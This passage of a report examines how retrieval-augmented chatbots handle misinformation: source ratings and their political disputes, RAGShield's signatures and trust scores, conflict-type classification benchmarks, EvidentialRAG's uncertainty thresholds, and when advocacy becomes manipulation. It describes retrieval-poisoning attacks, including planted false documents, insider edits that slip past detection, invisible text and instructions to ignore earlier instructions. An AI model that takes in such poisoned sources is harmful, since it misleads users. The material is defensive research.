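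Blocking sources can remove useful evidence. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude warned that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. With TASS and Sputnik blocked, it might have found only copies of the story on unfamiliar sites, with less evidence that the story was suspect. In a data void, telling the generator who owns a source may work better than hiding the source, though GDI didn't compare the two.

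To measure the effect of a list, an operator also has to read the answers. Claude searched the web in two ways and only one produced citations, so counting links would have missed some of the sources it used.

### Keeping a record of every change

An operator that controls its own collection can check who wrote each document before letting it in. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) proposes this for government chatbots that answer questions about taxes and benefits. The publisher signs a hash of the document, along with its source and the time, using a private cryptographic key. Software can then verify that the document came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. Before computing the hash, RAGShield removes invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide text from human readers. It blocks a document if more than 20% of the content was hidden.

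Each source also has a trust value t, from 1.0 for laws and official regulations to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned documents. RAGShield uses it in the ranking:

score = similarity to the question × t^α

The operator chooses α, which sets how strongly trust affects a document's score. With α at 1, a public comment with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.27, while a tax agency's page with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.48, because agency publications have a trust value of 0.8.

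Signatures can't stop an employee with a valid key, so RAGShield also compares each new document with the existing collection. It looks for documents that seem to contradict an official source, that no other document supports, or that are unusually far from others on the same topic.

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 8% to 13% of questions. Signatures alone stopped all attacks by outsiders but none by insiders. The full system stopped every attack in the main test, but so did comparison with existing documents alone, so this test doesn't show that signatures make the full system safer.

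Insiders succeeded much more often when they altered documents already in the collection. Patil replaced 20 of them with versions in which one number was different, such as 1789 instead of 1788, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. RAGShield compares only new documents with the collection, so it never examined the altered ones. The changes were also too small for its comparisons to detect, since the old and new versions had an average similarity of 0.996. Patil proposes storing each document's hash and checking it regularly, which would reveal any change. Someone other than the editor would still have to approve each change, because a hash can't distinguish a correction from a falsehood.

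RAGShield may also raise false alarms that the test didn't detect. It treats a new document as a possible contradiction if its similarity to an official one is between 0.55 and 0.92, roughly meaning that it covers the same subject without being a copy. An honest update to the tax rules would fit that description. Patil reports no false alarms, but describes no test with honest new documents. Patil also simulated the signatures and the rival defences in the test, and most government documents don't yet have signatures to check.

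### The case against source ratings

New outlets have no track record. Suppose a reporter sets up a website in Norwell and is the first to reveal that the council miscounted its traffic. Under RAGShield's rules, an unsigned page has a trust value of 0.1, so even with a similarity of 0.95 it would rank below an official page with a similarity of 0.2. Small outlets and those in less common languages face a similar problem if raters haven't assessed them yet. A block list doesn't penalize unrated sites, but that means it also lets through new propaganda sites.

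A highly rated source can also contain errors. The clinic's leaflet with the misprinted dose would have a high rating, and a generator trained to rely on highly rated passages might become more likely to repeat the mistake. A poorly rated outlet may also publish plenty of accurate material. Blocking sites in the Pravda network could exclude correct football scores, for example, though those would be easy to find elsewhere.

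Source ratings also depend on who makes them. In December 2022 GDI named ten American news sites as carrying the greatest risk of disinformation, including the New York Post and the libertarian magazine Reason. Critics pointed out that the ten were mostly conservative or libertarian. GDI had marked Reason down largely because it lacked published policies on matters such as fact-checking and corrections, which is a different fault from printing falsehoods. GDI responds that its ratings estimate risk from both an outlet's content and its editorial practices, and that advertisers are free to decide what they fund. Such an estimate is a reasonable basis for an advertiser's decision, but a weak one for telling a language model that an article is false.

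GDI also counts more than false statements as disinformation. In 2024 the British site UnHerd complained that it had lost advertising because of a poor GDI rating. GDI stood by the rating and cited what it considered anti-LGBTQI+ narratives on the site. UnHerd regarded the articles as legitimate opinion, and more fact-checking couldn't settle that disagreement.

The dispute has reached the courts in the United States. In 2023 two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, joined Texas in suing the State Department over its support for NewsGuard and GDI, which they called government-backed censorship. NewsGuard says it applies the same published, apolitical criteria to every site, asks outlets for comment before criticising them, and rates some conservative outlets above liberal ones. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from NewsGuard and approved an advertising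 merger on terms that, according to NewsGuard, prevented the merged company from using its ratings. NewsGuard sued the commission in February 2026 for violating its right to free speech. In December 2025 the State Department barred GDI's co-founder Clare Melford from entering the country, accusing her and four other Europeans of promoting censorship of Americans. GDI called the ban government censorship.

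None of this proves that the ratings are inaccurate, since outlets have an interest in attacking a rater that gives them a low score. But the raters have interests too. GDI supplies exclusion lists to advertising companies, and in its October study it proposes such a list for chatbots. The list would cover only sites attributed to hostile states, so it would not address misleading articles from anyone else. This narrow scope makes it easier to defend than a general quality score, because outsiders can check evidence of ownership or state control.

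## Classifying why sources disagree

Majority votes and source ratings help a system choose between sources that disagree, but sometimes none of the sources is wrong. Two government pages may give different passport fees because one is older, and two economists may disagree about a road charge even though they accept the same figures. To avoid deleting accurate sources, a system can first classify the conflict type, which is the reason the sources disagree.

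Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, define five types and a proper response to each. Their test set, CONFLICTS, came out of Google Research and includes these examples:

| Type | Question and what the sources state | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" | Give one direct answer |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? Bus lanes can make buses faster, but driving is faster for US commuters | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
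| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Some sources recommend it and others advise against it | Report the disagreement and summarise each view neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? 35, 37 and 38 | Prefer the newest figure, and mention the older ones if useful |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? 4 April 2017 and 30 May 2017 | Ignore the wrong source and answer from reliable ones |

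The misinformation type doesn't depend on the author's intent, so it includes honest mistakes. In the *Prison Break* example, the season ended on 30 May, so someone probably confused the end date with the premiere date. A model could also mishandle this question even if its answer includes the right date. One sample answer gives 4 April as the premiere date but tries to reconcile the two sources by adding that the season "was released" on 30 May, which repeats the error.

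### Could one person accept all the answers?

Complementary information and conflicting opinions can look alike because the sources give different answers in both cases. Cattan and colleagues separate them by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once.

Suppose one page says that a humidifier eases a cough caused by dry air, and another says that it does nothing for croup. Both claims could be true, so the information is complementary, and a good answer would explain when a humidifier helps. If one page said that moist air shortens croup and another said that it doesn't, the claims would contradict each other, and the answer should report the disagreement.

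The result of this test depends on how much of each page the system reads. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's short previews gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a first car. A retriever that cuts such details can make compatible sources appear to contradict each other, so Cattan and colleagues used longer extracts from the pages as well as the previews.

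The boundary can be unclear even with enough text. In the diabetes example, a doctor might accept that fasting reduced patients' need for insulin in a few small studies and still advise against fasting because it is too risky.

Models also perform poorly on the test. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, asked decision models whether all the answers to a question could be correct. A decision model returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. One of them, Jev 1.13, gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 for complementary information and 0.69 for conflicting opinions. When the researchers inferred the type from this and four other yes-or-no questions, Jev 1.13 classified 89 of 102 cases of conflicting opinions as complementary. A generator that relied on those labels would blend opposing views into one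 answer and hide the dispute. All 11 decision models were more accurate when they chose directly from the five types.

### Five cases of misinformation

CONFLICTS has 458 queries with an average of 9.2 search results each. Cattan and colleagues took the queries from existing collections, including questions about fast-changing facts, questions whose answers depend on the time or place, and the contentious yes-or-no questions from Wan, Wallace and Klein. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled each query and then settled their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 queries, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5.

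Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation is rare among the top ten results because search engines demote or block poor pages. They warn that the proportions may not match those in ordinary searches because they chose the queries.

That warning applies to the five cases of misinformation too. None of the query collections was built around false stories in circulation. The definition also requires sources to disagree, so if every page in a data void repeated the same invented claim, the correct label would be "no conflict".

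A later test set suggests that the figure also depends on who labels the cases and how they select them. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses 508 queries from the same collections with newly retrieved web pages. It classifies 36 of them (7%) as misinformation, compared with 1% in CONFLICTS. Language models did much of the annotation, and the reviewers considered how clear the conflict was when selecting cases, so 7% isn't a natural rate either.

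### How much the type improves an answer

Cattan and colleagues tested whether models respond better when given the conflict type. They gave several models the queries and search results, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each answer was appropriate for the type of conflict. On 100 answers, its verdicts matched human judgements 89% of the time.

With an ordinary prompt, between 59% and 68% of answers were proper. When the prompt included the true type of disagreement, between 88% and 91% were, an average gain of 24 points. A real system has to predict the type, and models that did this in a separate step before answering gained only 9 points. The researchers report a gain of 5.5 points when models did both in one step, but their published scores give an average gain of 6.8.

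For Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, the only model with published results by type, most of the gain came from questions with conflicting opinions. When the model wasn't given the type, only 36.2% of its answers to these questions were proper, because it often gave one view or strongly favoured one. When it was given the true type, 87.9% were proper. Weighted by the number of queries, this improvement accounts for about 13 points of the model's 21-point gain. On outdated information and misinformation together, the share of proper answers rose only from 74.2% to 80.3%.

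Including the type of disagreement in the prompt didn't make models more likely to give the correct answer either. For questions with one correct answer, responses contained it 89.6% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 89.2% when the prompt included the true type, averaged across the models. The type therefore helps mainly with presenting a dispute fairly, and much less with rejecting a false source.

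The 24-point gain also seems to depend heavily on the judge. Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment on 406 of the queries, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the answers:

| Type given to the generator | Proper answers, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proper answers, judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| True type | 95.3% | 96.8% |

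In the original study, the true type raised this model's score by 22 points, from 65.7% to 88.0%. Here it raised the score by 7.4 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Khatri and colleagues explain that their judge rated answers more generously, which left less room for improvement. With the second judge, the true type still helped but a predicted type did not. Neither judge saw the search results, so neither could check whether an answer described the sources accurately.

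### How well models classify conflicts

In October 2026, Khatri and colleagues tested all 11 decision models available through one commercial service. They used the original instructions, definitions and examples, and set aside 52 queries for choosing settings. The models classified between 50.0% and 67.0% of the remaining 406 queries correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a conventional language model, classified 70.0% correctly. Always choosing "no conflict" would score 35%.

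People don't fully agree on the types either. In Mishra and colleagues' training data, two reviewers chose the same type for 83% of examples, with a kappa of 0.77. The reviewers started from a label proposed by language models, which probably raised their agreement. A classifier that scored 100% on CONFLICTS might therefore just be matching one group's judgement on the borderline cases.

The main advantage of decision models is speed. They took between 0.26 and 0.72 seconds per query and cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with 2.18 seconds and $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator can also combine the two. When Khatri and colleagues sent the quarter of queries on which a decision model was least confident to Gemini, 8 of the 11 combinations were statistically tied with Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. (With 406 queries, a tie could still hide a loss of a few points.)

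Every model did badly on misinformation. The best F1 among the decision models was 11.8 out of 100, and seven of them scored zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 25.0. But the test had only four cases of misinformation, so these scores are very unstable. An F1 of 25.0 could mean that a model flagged four examples and was right about one, or that it flagged twelve and was right about two.

The instructions may have added to the confusion. Their example of misinformation is a source that names Tel Aviv instead of Jerusalem as the capital of Israel. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem, but most countries don't recognise the city as the capital, so many people would call this a political dispute. A system that followed the example would leave out one side, whereas the proper response to conflicting opinions is to report both.

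Khatri and colleagues found that removing every publication date, or adding each result's rank by age, made no significant difference in any of 22 tests, although they had expected models to use dates to recognise outdated information. The models seem to rely on the text instead, including phrases such as "former" and "as of". Dates can still be useful to the rest of the system. A classifier might correctly label two passport fees as a case of outdated information, but the generator would still need the dates to identify the newer page.

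The order of the search results made more difference. Shuffling them changed the predicted type for 5% to 42% of queries, depending on the decision model (9% with Gemini 3.8 Flash). Some of those changes were random, because a few models gave different labels even when the input was identical. Shuffling rarely changed overall accuracy, since about as many labels became right as became wrong, but a user could get a different kind of answer depending on the order.

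### One false source among several good ones

Because four cases were too few, Khatri and colleagues made more. They took 96 queries that the annotators had labelled "no conflict" and replaced the correct answer in one search result with a plausible wrong one from GPT-4.1-mini. The correct label for the altered set was now "misinformation". They then compared each model's results on the altered (planted) and original (clean) versions of the same query. Here are five of the decision models and Gemini:

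| Model | Planted versions labelled misinformation | Clean versions labelled misinformation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 66.7% | 17.7% | 0.81 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 50.0% | 3.1% | 0.86 |
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 41.7% | 2.1% | 0.85 |
| Baseten Elephant-1 | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.78 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 7.3% | 2.1% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% | 3.1% | Not available |

The AUC here measures how well the probability of misinformation separates planted versions from clean ones. Gemini returned only a label, so it has no AUC. Elephant-1 labelled only 11.5% of the planted versions as misinformation, but its AUC was 0.78, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so its probabilities contain information that its labels don't.

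The label can stay the same after a result is altered because it is the type with the highest probability. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.85 to "no conflict" and 0.03 to "misinformation" for a clean set of results, and 0.55 and 0.25 after one result is altered. The label is "no conflict" both times, although the probability of misinformation has risen about eightfold. "No conflict" may reasonably remain the most likely type if eight of nine sources still agree.

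An operator could ignore the label and flag any set of results with a probability of misinformation above, say, 0.15. Khatri and colleagues recommend a lower threshold like this but didn't measure how many false alarms it would cause. Even with the best AUC, 0.86, a clean version would get a higher probability than a version with misinformation in about one in seven pairs. An operator would also need realistic examples to set the threshold, and the researchers' development set contained just one natural case of misinformation.

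Some wrong labels would do more harm than others. Gemini labelled 28% of the planted versions "no conflict". That might do little harm, because the generator would give one direct answer and most sources supported the right one. Gemini labelled another 20% as some other type, such as complementary or outdated information. If the system treated the false answer as complementary, it would include it alongside the true one. If the system treated the conflict as outdated information and the false page was the newest, it might prefer the false answer.

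The label applies to the whole set of results, so even a correct label doesn't identify the false source. The system would still need to check the claims or rate the sources to find it. The planted versions were also an easy case, with one wrong name or number among several sources that mostly agreed. If a campaign had filled half the results with the same false story, a model might well label the set "conflicting opinions", and the generator would then present the story as one side of a debate.

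### Telling the user about the disagreement

Some systems tell the user about a conflict instead of trying to resolve it. In Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, a small language model reads each retrieved passage and scores the evidence it gives for each candidate answer. The system turns these scores into beliefs and leaves some weight for ignorance:

belief in an answer = evidence for it / (total evidence + number of candidate answers)

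ignorance = number of candidate answers / (total evidence + number of candidate answers)

Suppose one passage dates the start of the Norwell charge to 2021 and another to 2019, each with an evidence score of 8. Each passage gives its own year a belief of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for ignorance. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. EvidentialRAG then calculates

uncertainty = (ignorance of the first × ignorance of the second) + 0.6 × conflict

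which gives 0.04 + 0.384, or about 0.42. If both passages had given 2021, the uncertainty would have been only 0.04.

Below 0.35, the generator gives a single answer. Between 0.35 and 0.65, it reports that the sources disagree and presents the competing claims. At 0.65 or above, it gives no definite answer and describes what further evidence is needed. In the example, the user would see both years.

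The system adds passages one at a time, so the result depends on their order. If two passages give 2021 and one gives 2019, all with equally strong evidence, the uncertainty is 0.47 when the 2019 passage comes last but 0.22 when it comes first or second. The user would hear about the disagreement only when the 2019 passage comes last.

Hossain and colleagues tested EvidentialRAG on a portion of CRAG, a set of factual questions, where the evidence was unreliable or contradictory. Compared with Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks the quality of retrieved passages, EvidentialRAG reduced the share of answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim from 45.3% to 34.8%. The share that properly acknowledged a conflict rose from 35.2% to 51.2%. EvidentialRAG also declined to answer more often (39.2% versus 25.1%), which may explain part of the improvement. But on questions without contradictory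 evidence, it declined only 5.2% of the time, less often than Corrective RAG.

Lower thresholds made the system decline more questions than higher thresholds did (48.5% versus 28.4%), yet a larger share of its answers contained an unsupported claim (38.2% versus 32.1%). A more cautious system should make fewer such claims, so the thresholds may not work as intended.

EvidentialRAG's bigger limitation is that it measures how much the sources disagree but doesn't identify the reason. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that it treats all passages as equally reliable. Its test counts an answer as a success if it sets out the competing claims without choosing between them. That is a good way to answer the question about fasting and diabetes, but a poor way to answer the one about *Prison Break*, because one of the dates is wrong.

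Mishra and colleagues train models to work out why sources disagree before answering. In their method, first published in December 2025, the model writes out its reasoning in steps. It decides whether each document supports an answer fully, partly or not at all, and notes a key fact from each useful one. Then it chooses one of the five conflict types, and finally it writes an answer with citations or declines to answer. For misinformation, Mishra and colleagues want the answer to correct the false claim openly and explain why it is wrong, while Cattan and colleagues would leave the claim out. An open correction would help a user who has already seen the claim elsewhere.

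The researchers trained four open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 736 new examples. In 128 of these, the documents didn't contain enough evidence for an answer. The F1 for recognising when to decline was at most 0.43 before training and at least 0.83 afterwards. Most of that gain probably came from examples of when to decline, not from the traces. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.02 before training, 0.80 after training on final answers alone and 0.93 after training with traces.

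This F1 also measures whether a model recognises missing evidence, which isn't the same as handling disagreement. The share of answers that suited their conflict type rose less, from 66–81% to 77–82%. Giving the trained models the true type added only 1.3 points on average, so mistakes about the type don't seem to limit them much. Training didn't consistently make the models more likely to adopt the correct answer.

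Mishra and colleagues can't yet show whether the trained models handle false sources properly. Language models scored the answers, and on questions involving misinformation they agreed with human reviewers only 58% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. The human reviewers agreed with one another on 86% of those answers, so the problem is probably the automatic scoring.

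## Telling manipulation from honest advocacy

A system that labels a disagreement "conflicting opinions" will normally present both sides, but the label doesn't show whether the people on each side believe what they write. Shopkeepers may make the same arguments against a road charge as a lobby group secretly paid by a car-park company to oppose it, and most people would call only the lobby group manipulative.

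### What manipulation is

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three kinds. Some treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Others treat it as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason. A third group treats it as pressure that falls short of force, such as nagging. Pressure matters least for retrieved documents, because a web page can hardly apply it.

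Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. Noggle objects that people call guilt trips manipulation even though they usually notice them. Susser and colleagues would say that someone who lays an obvious guilt trip has tried to manipulate but failed to hide the attempt.

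These accounts suggest three marks of manipulation: the author intends to influence the reader, conceals something that matters, and gets around the reader's judgement instead of informing it. The marks help to separate manipulation from error, persuasion and advocacy:

| | Intent to influence | Concealment | Getting around the reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error, such as the clinic's misprinted dose | Not towards the mistake | No | No |
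| Persuasion, such as a review of trials that recommends a treatment | Yes | No | No |
| Honest advocacy, such as a signed campaign leaflet | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Manipulation, such as an article from a disguised lobby group | Yes | Usually | Usually |

Honest advocates may appeal to fear or pity. Noggle points out that graphic pictures of the harm from smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even if they tell the viewer nothing new. Concealment is therefore the main difference between manipulation and honest advocacy.

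### What a text can show

A text hardly shows its author's intent. "Moist air cures croup" reads the same whether the author is a retired doctor who believes it or a manufacturer who doesn't. Wan and colleagues proposed having a model write warnings about deceptive intent, but the model would also have difficulty detecting that intent from the text.

Concealment is a little easier to detect, because a detector can check whether a text names its funder. But an article without a funding statement may have no funder. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports on a study of 106 reviews of passive smoking, three-quarters of which didn't disclose their funding. A detector that treated a missing funding statement as concealment would have flagged most of those reviews.

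Attempts to get around a reader's judgement are the easiest to see, and persuasion-technique classifiers can find some signs of them, such as loaded language. Other influences look ordinary. Noggle cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive than if told that 10% die. Both figures are accurate, and a surgeon who gives both still has to put one first. Philosophers disagree about when such framing is manipulative.

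Manipulation is easier to tell from honest advocacy when the reader is a language model. Invisible text and instructions to ignore earlier instructions give no reason to believe a claim, and honest authors rarely need them. A detector can flag both without knowing who wrote the page.

### Two identical articles

Suppose a Norwell shopkeeper publishes an article arguing that the road charge will close small shops, and believes every word. Norwell Families First, a group secretly funded by the car-park company, publishes an identical article, although its staff privately think the charge makes no difference to shops. Only the group is manipulating its readers. A classifier that reads only the text must give both articles the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them.

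This puts a limit on the classifier's accuracy. If 100 sites published the article and 30 of them were disguised front groups, flagging every copy would produce 70 errors and flagging none would produce 30. No rule based on the text alone could do better than 30. In general,

lowest possible error rate = min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the probability that someone who publishes such a text is manipulating. For an instruction hidden in invisible characters, p is close to 1 and the text is nearly enough. For an ordinary opinion article, p may be anywhere in between, and a classifier can only learn what tends to go with manipulation.

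The argument assumes that manipulation depends on facts about the author. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant of this kind. But philosophers disagree about which facts matter. Some hold that manipulators offer reasons they regard as bad, which fits the front group but not the shopkeeper. Others hold that the reasons must be objectively bad. On that view, the two articles' reasons are equally good or bad, but a classifier would need information about whether the charge really closes shops, and that isn't in the text either.

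On Michael Klenk's account, which Noggle also describes, manipulation is a kind of negligence. Someone manipulates people by influencing them without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. A careless shopkeeper could therefore manipulate customers without lying, and the classifier would need information about how carefully she had checked her argument.

If front groups usually write differently from shopkeepers, a classifier that recognises the difference could be right most of the time, even without certainty about any one document. But its mistakes would mainly affect sincere people who agree with a front group or repeat its arguments. A front group could also copy an honest campaigner's style to lower its own score.

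A better reply is that the operator wants to protect users from false conclusions and needn't judge anybody's motives. If the article misleads, it does so no matter who wrote it, so the system should treat both copies alike. Noggle reports that some philosophers hold a similar view. Anne Barnhill, for instance, argues that for many practical purposes, people should identify the feature that seems manipulative and ask whether it is a problem, rather than first agree on a definition of manipulation.

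This reply works for deciding whether to remove an article, but the author's interests still affect how much weight its conclusion deserves. Suppose an independent researcher has an 80% chance of reporting that the charge hurts shops if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A reader who starts out thinking harm is 50% likely should raise that to 89% (0.8/0.9) after seeing such a report. The front group would publish the same conclusion either way, so its report should leave the reader at 50%.

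That calculation applies only to claims the reader has to take on trust. If both articles cite a traffic count that anyone can look up, the count is equally good evidence in either. The operator therefore has a reason to find out who paid for an article, even if it never tries to work out what the author believed.

### Judging behaviour instead

Investigators of online campaigns have largely moved from judging texts to judging what people do with them. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, distinguishes between a campaign's actors, their behaviour and their content. The actors know what they are doing and hide who they are. Behaviour means techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. She suggests that content attracts the most regulation because it is the part everyone can see.

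In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people running them had coordinated and used fake accounts. It said it had acted on "their behavior, not the content they posted". Under a rule like this, a platform would remove the front group's fake accounts but leave the shopkeeper's post alone, even if both had posted the same article.

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, proposed a similar definition in *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021). It covers activity that is mostly legal but manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that could harm values, procedures or political processes. The EEAS calls proving intent a key challenge and proposes inferring it from the techniques that an actor combines and repeats. For example, one false post could be a mistake, but setting up a string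 of fake news sites shows intent.

EU DisinfoLab's *Incident qualification* (2026), a checklist for investigators, lists signs of coordination:

- accounts that people created, or posts that they published, at about the same time
- the same text, hashtags or images across languages or platforms
- tight groups of accounts that mostly follow one another
- shared IP addresses, devices or analytics IDs (codes that measure a site's traffic)
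- automated posting

Under the checklist, content can count as foreign manipulation even if it is true. Sharing a false claim in good faith doesn't count. The checklist also includes the warning that "Endorsement is not attribution", so reposting a state outlet's article doesn't prove that someone works for that state.

Honest campaigns also coordinate. A charity may ask 500 supporters to post the same message on the same morning, and a detector that looks for matching times and copied text would flag them. Coordination is much stronger evidence of manipulation when the participants also pretend to be unconnected. Even disguise is ambiguous evidence because, as François points out, anonymity and pseudonyms protect vulnerable people. Some of EU DisinfoLab's signs of foreign involvement, such as poor language, foreign names and activity in another time zone, also apply to many migrants.

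Attribution often remains uncertain even for specialists. EEAS (2026) counted 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. The other 65% were unattributed but showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Among about 3,000 of the most active channels, 86% were "state-aligned". According to EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project against disinformation, such channels show systematic alignment and similar behaviour but can't necessarily be attributed to a state. A sincere supporter of Russian policy who posts often could resemble such a channel. The EEAS warns that its sample is selective, and 88% of the recorded content came from X, partly because data from X are easier to obtain.

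The operator of a retrieval system has less evidence than these investigators, and far less than a social media platform. It can compare wording and publication dates, and it may find the same analytics ID in the code of supposedly separate sites, but it can't see who logged in from where or who paid an author. Behaviour is a better basis for judging manipulation than style, but many of the relevant facts aren't in the retrieved pages.

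### Tobacco research

The tobacco industry's research programme is one of the clearest cases of manipulation. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 with John W. Hill, a public relations executive who convinced them to fund science in order to create doubt. Part of the strategy was to amplify scientists who were already sceptical that smoking caused disease, so some of those scientists were probably sincere.

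The industry later did the same for passive smoking. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes a Philip Morris plan for regional teams of "independent" experts, overseen by a "coordinating scientist and American lawyers". *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* recounts that a US federal court eventually found a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public".

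Intent and concealment are plain here, but the texts often lack the third mark. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* quotes talking points that Philip Morris prepared in the 1990s. They cited scientific studies linking children's breathing problems to damp, infections and cooking with gas, while denying that tobacco smoke was to blame. In El Salvador, the company helped an air-quality laboratory gain international certification. *Philip Morris involvement in the development of an air quality laboratory* concludes that the industry used such institutions to divert attention to other pollutants. A certified laboratory could measure those pollutants correctly and still help divert attention from tobacco smoke.

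Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, tested what could have revealed the tobacco industry's influence. They collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors who didn't know who had written the reviews rated their quality. Of the 39 reviews that found passive smoking harmless, 29 had authors with known industry ties. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that only an author's ties to the industry predicted this conclusion.

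The odds ratio was 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The BMJ's news item reported this as "88 times more likely", which can't be right. At least 10 of the 77 reviews (13%) by authors without known ties found no harm, so authors with ties could have been at most about eight times as likely to find no harm. The effect is still very large, and a check of each article's quality would have missed it.

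A filter that removed every "no harm" review would also have removed those ten. Some of their authors may have had ties that Barnes and Bero didn't know about, but others presumably reached their conclusion honestly.

Behaviour-based criteria fit the tobacco case well, since the companies coordinated scientists and disguised their role. (The EEAS's definition wouldn't cover US companies that deceive Americans, because it requires a foreign actor.) But the criteria are hard to apply in time. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the evidence came from internal documents that whistleblowers and lawsuits brought to light. The court ruled in 2006, 52 years after the first committee. In 1985 a detector could have found reviews with undisclosed funding, but not the companies' plans.

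### The origin of COVID-19

Facebook tried judging content alone during the pandemic. In February 2021 it expanded the list of claims it would remove. According to WTTW News' *Facebook Won’t Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made*, the additions included the claim that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese laboratory, as well as false claims that vaccines were toxic or didn't work.

On 26 May, three and a half months later, Facebook stopped removing the claim that the virus was man-made. In an update to Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), the company cited continuing investigations and the advice of public health experts. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) noted that President Joe Biden had just ordered his aides to investigate the origin of the virus.

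The reversal showed that Facebook no longer considered the question settled enough to justify removal. It wasn't evidence that anyone had made the virus. In terms of the five conflict types, Facebook had treated a disputed research question as misinformation. The rest of the list was easier to defend because the claims about vaccines were false.

The removal rule didn't distinguish between people who may have wanted to stir up hostility by posting the claim and people who had read about it and found it plausible. A rule based on the behaviour that marks manipulation would have removed networks of fake accounts that promoted the claim and left other people's posts up, perhaps with a note that investigators hadn't reached a conclusion.

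The case also shows that a rule can easily cover more than its author means. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) describes the ban as covering posts that suggested the virus "emerged from a laboratory", while Facebook's update mentions only "man-made or manufactured". These are different claims, because a natural virus could escape from a laboratory that was studying it. Sentences making the two claims would have similar vectors, so a detector that looked for passages resembling a banned claim could easily have removed both.

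### An openly partisan report

Suppose a think tank called Open Roads campaigns against road charges. It discloses this on its website and lists its donors there, including a car-park company. It publishes a report on a road charge, with accurate figures on lost trade, one paragraph on cleaner air, and a recommendation to scrap the charge. On the same day, three allied groups quote the report in their newsletters.

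The authors clearly want to influence readers, but they don't hide who they are or who pays them. This separates them from front groups, which *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* defines as organizations that tobacco companies create or fund, usually while hiding or playing down the connection. A coordination detector might still flag Open Roads because of the simultaneous newsletters, and a stance classifier would find the report one-sided, but neither result means the report is dishonest.

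The report could still mislead. Noggle notes that choosing which accurate information to present may itself be manipulative, and a reader might not realise how much research on air quality the authors left out. If they left out a major contradictory study so that readers wouldn't find out about it, the report would start to look like manipulation despite the list of donors.

For a chatbot, the biggest risk is that the disclosure gets lost. The donors' names may be on a separate page, or in a passage that the retriever doesn't select. A reader of the website would know that Open Roads is a campaign group, but the generator may receive only "Trade fell by 12%". The system can then conceal advocacy that the publisher had disclosed. Attaching the publisher's name and declared interests to every passage would prevent this without requiring a judgement about motives. Somebody would still have to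 decide which interests to mention, and that could start the same arguments as the ratings of news sites did.

### False balance or suppression

A system that can't reliably identify manipulation will sometimes create false balance by giving a poorly supported view as much space as a well-supported one, and will sometimes suppress a minority view that may be right.

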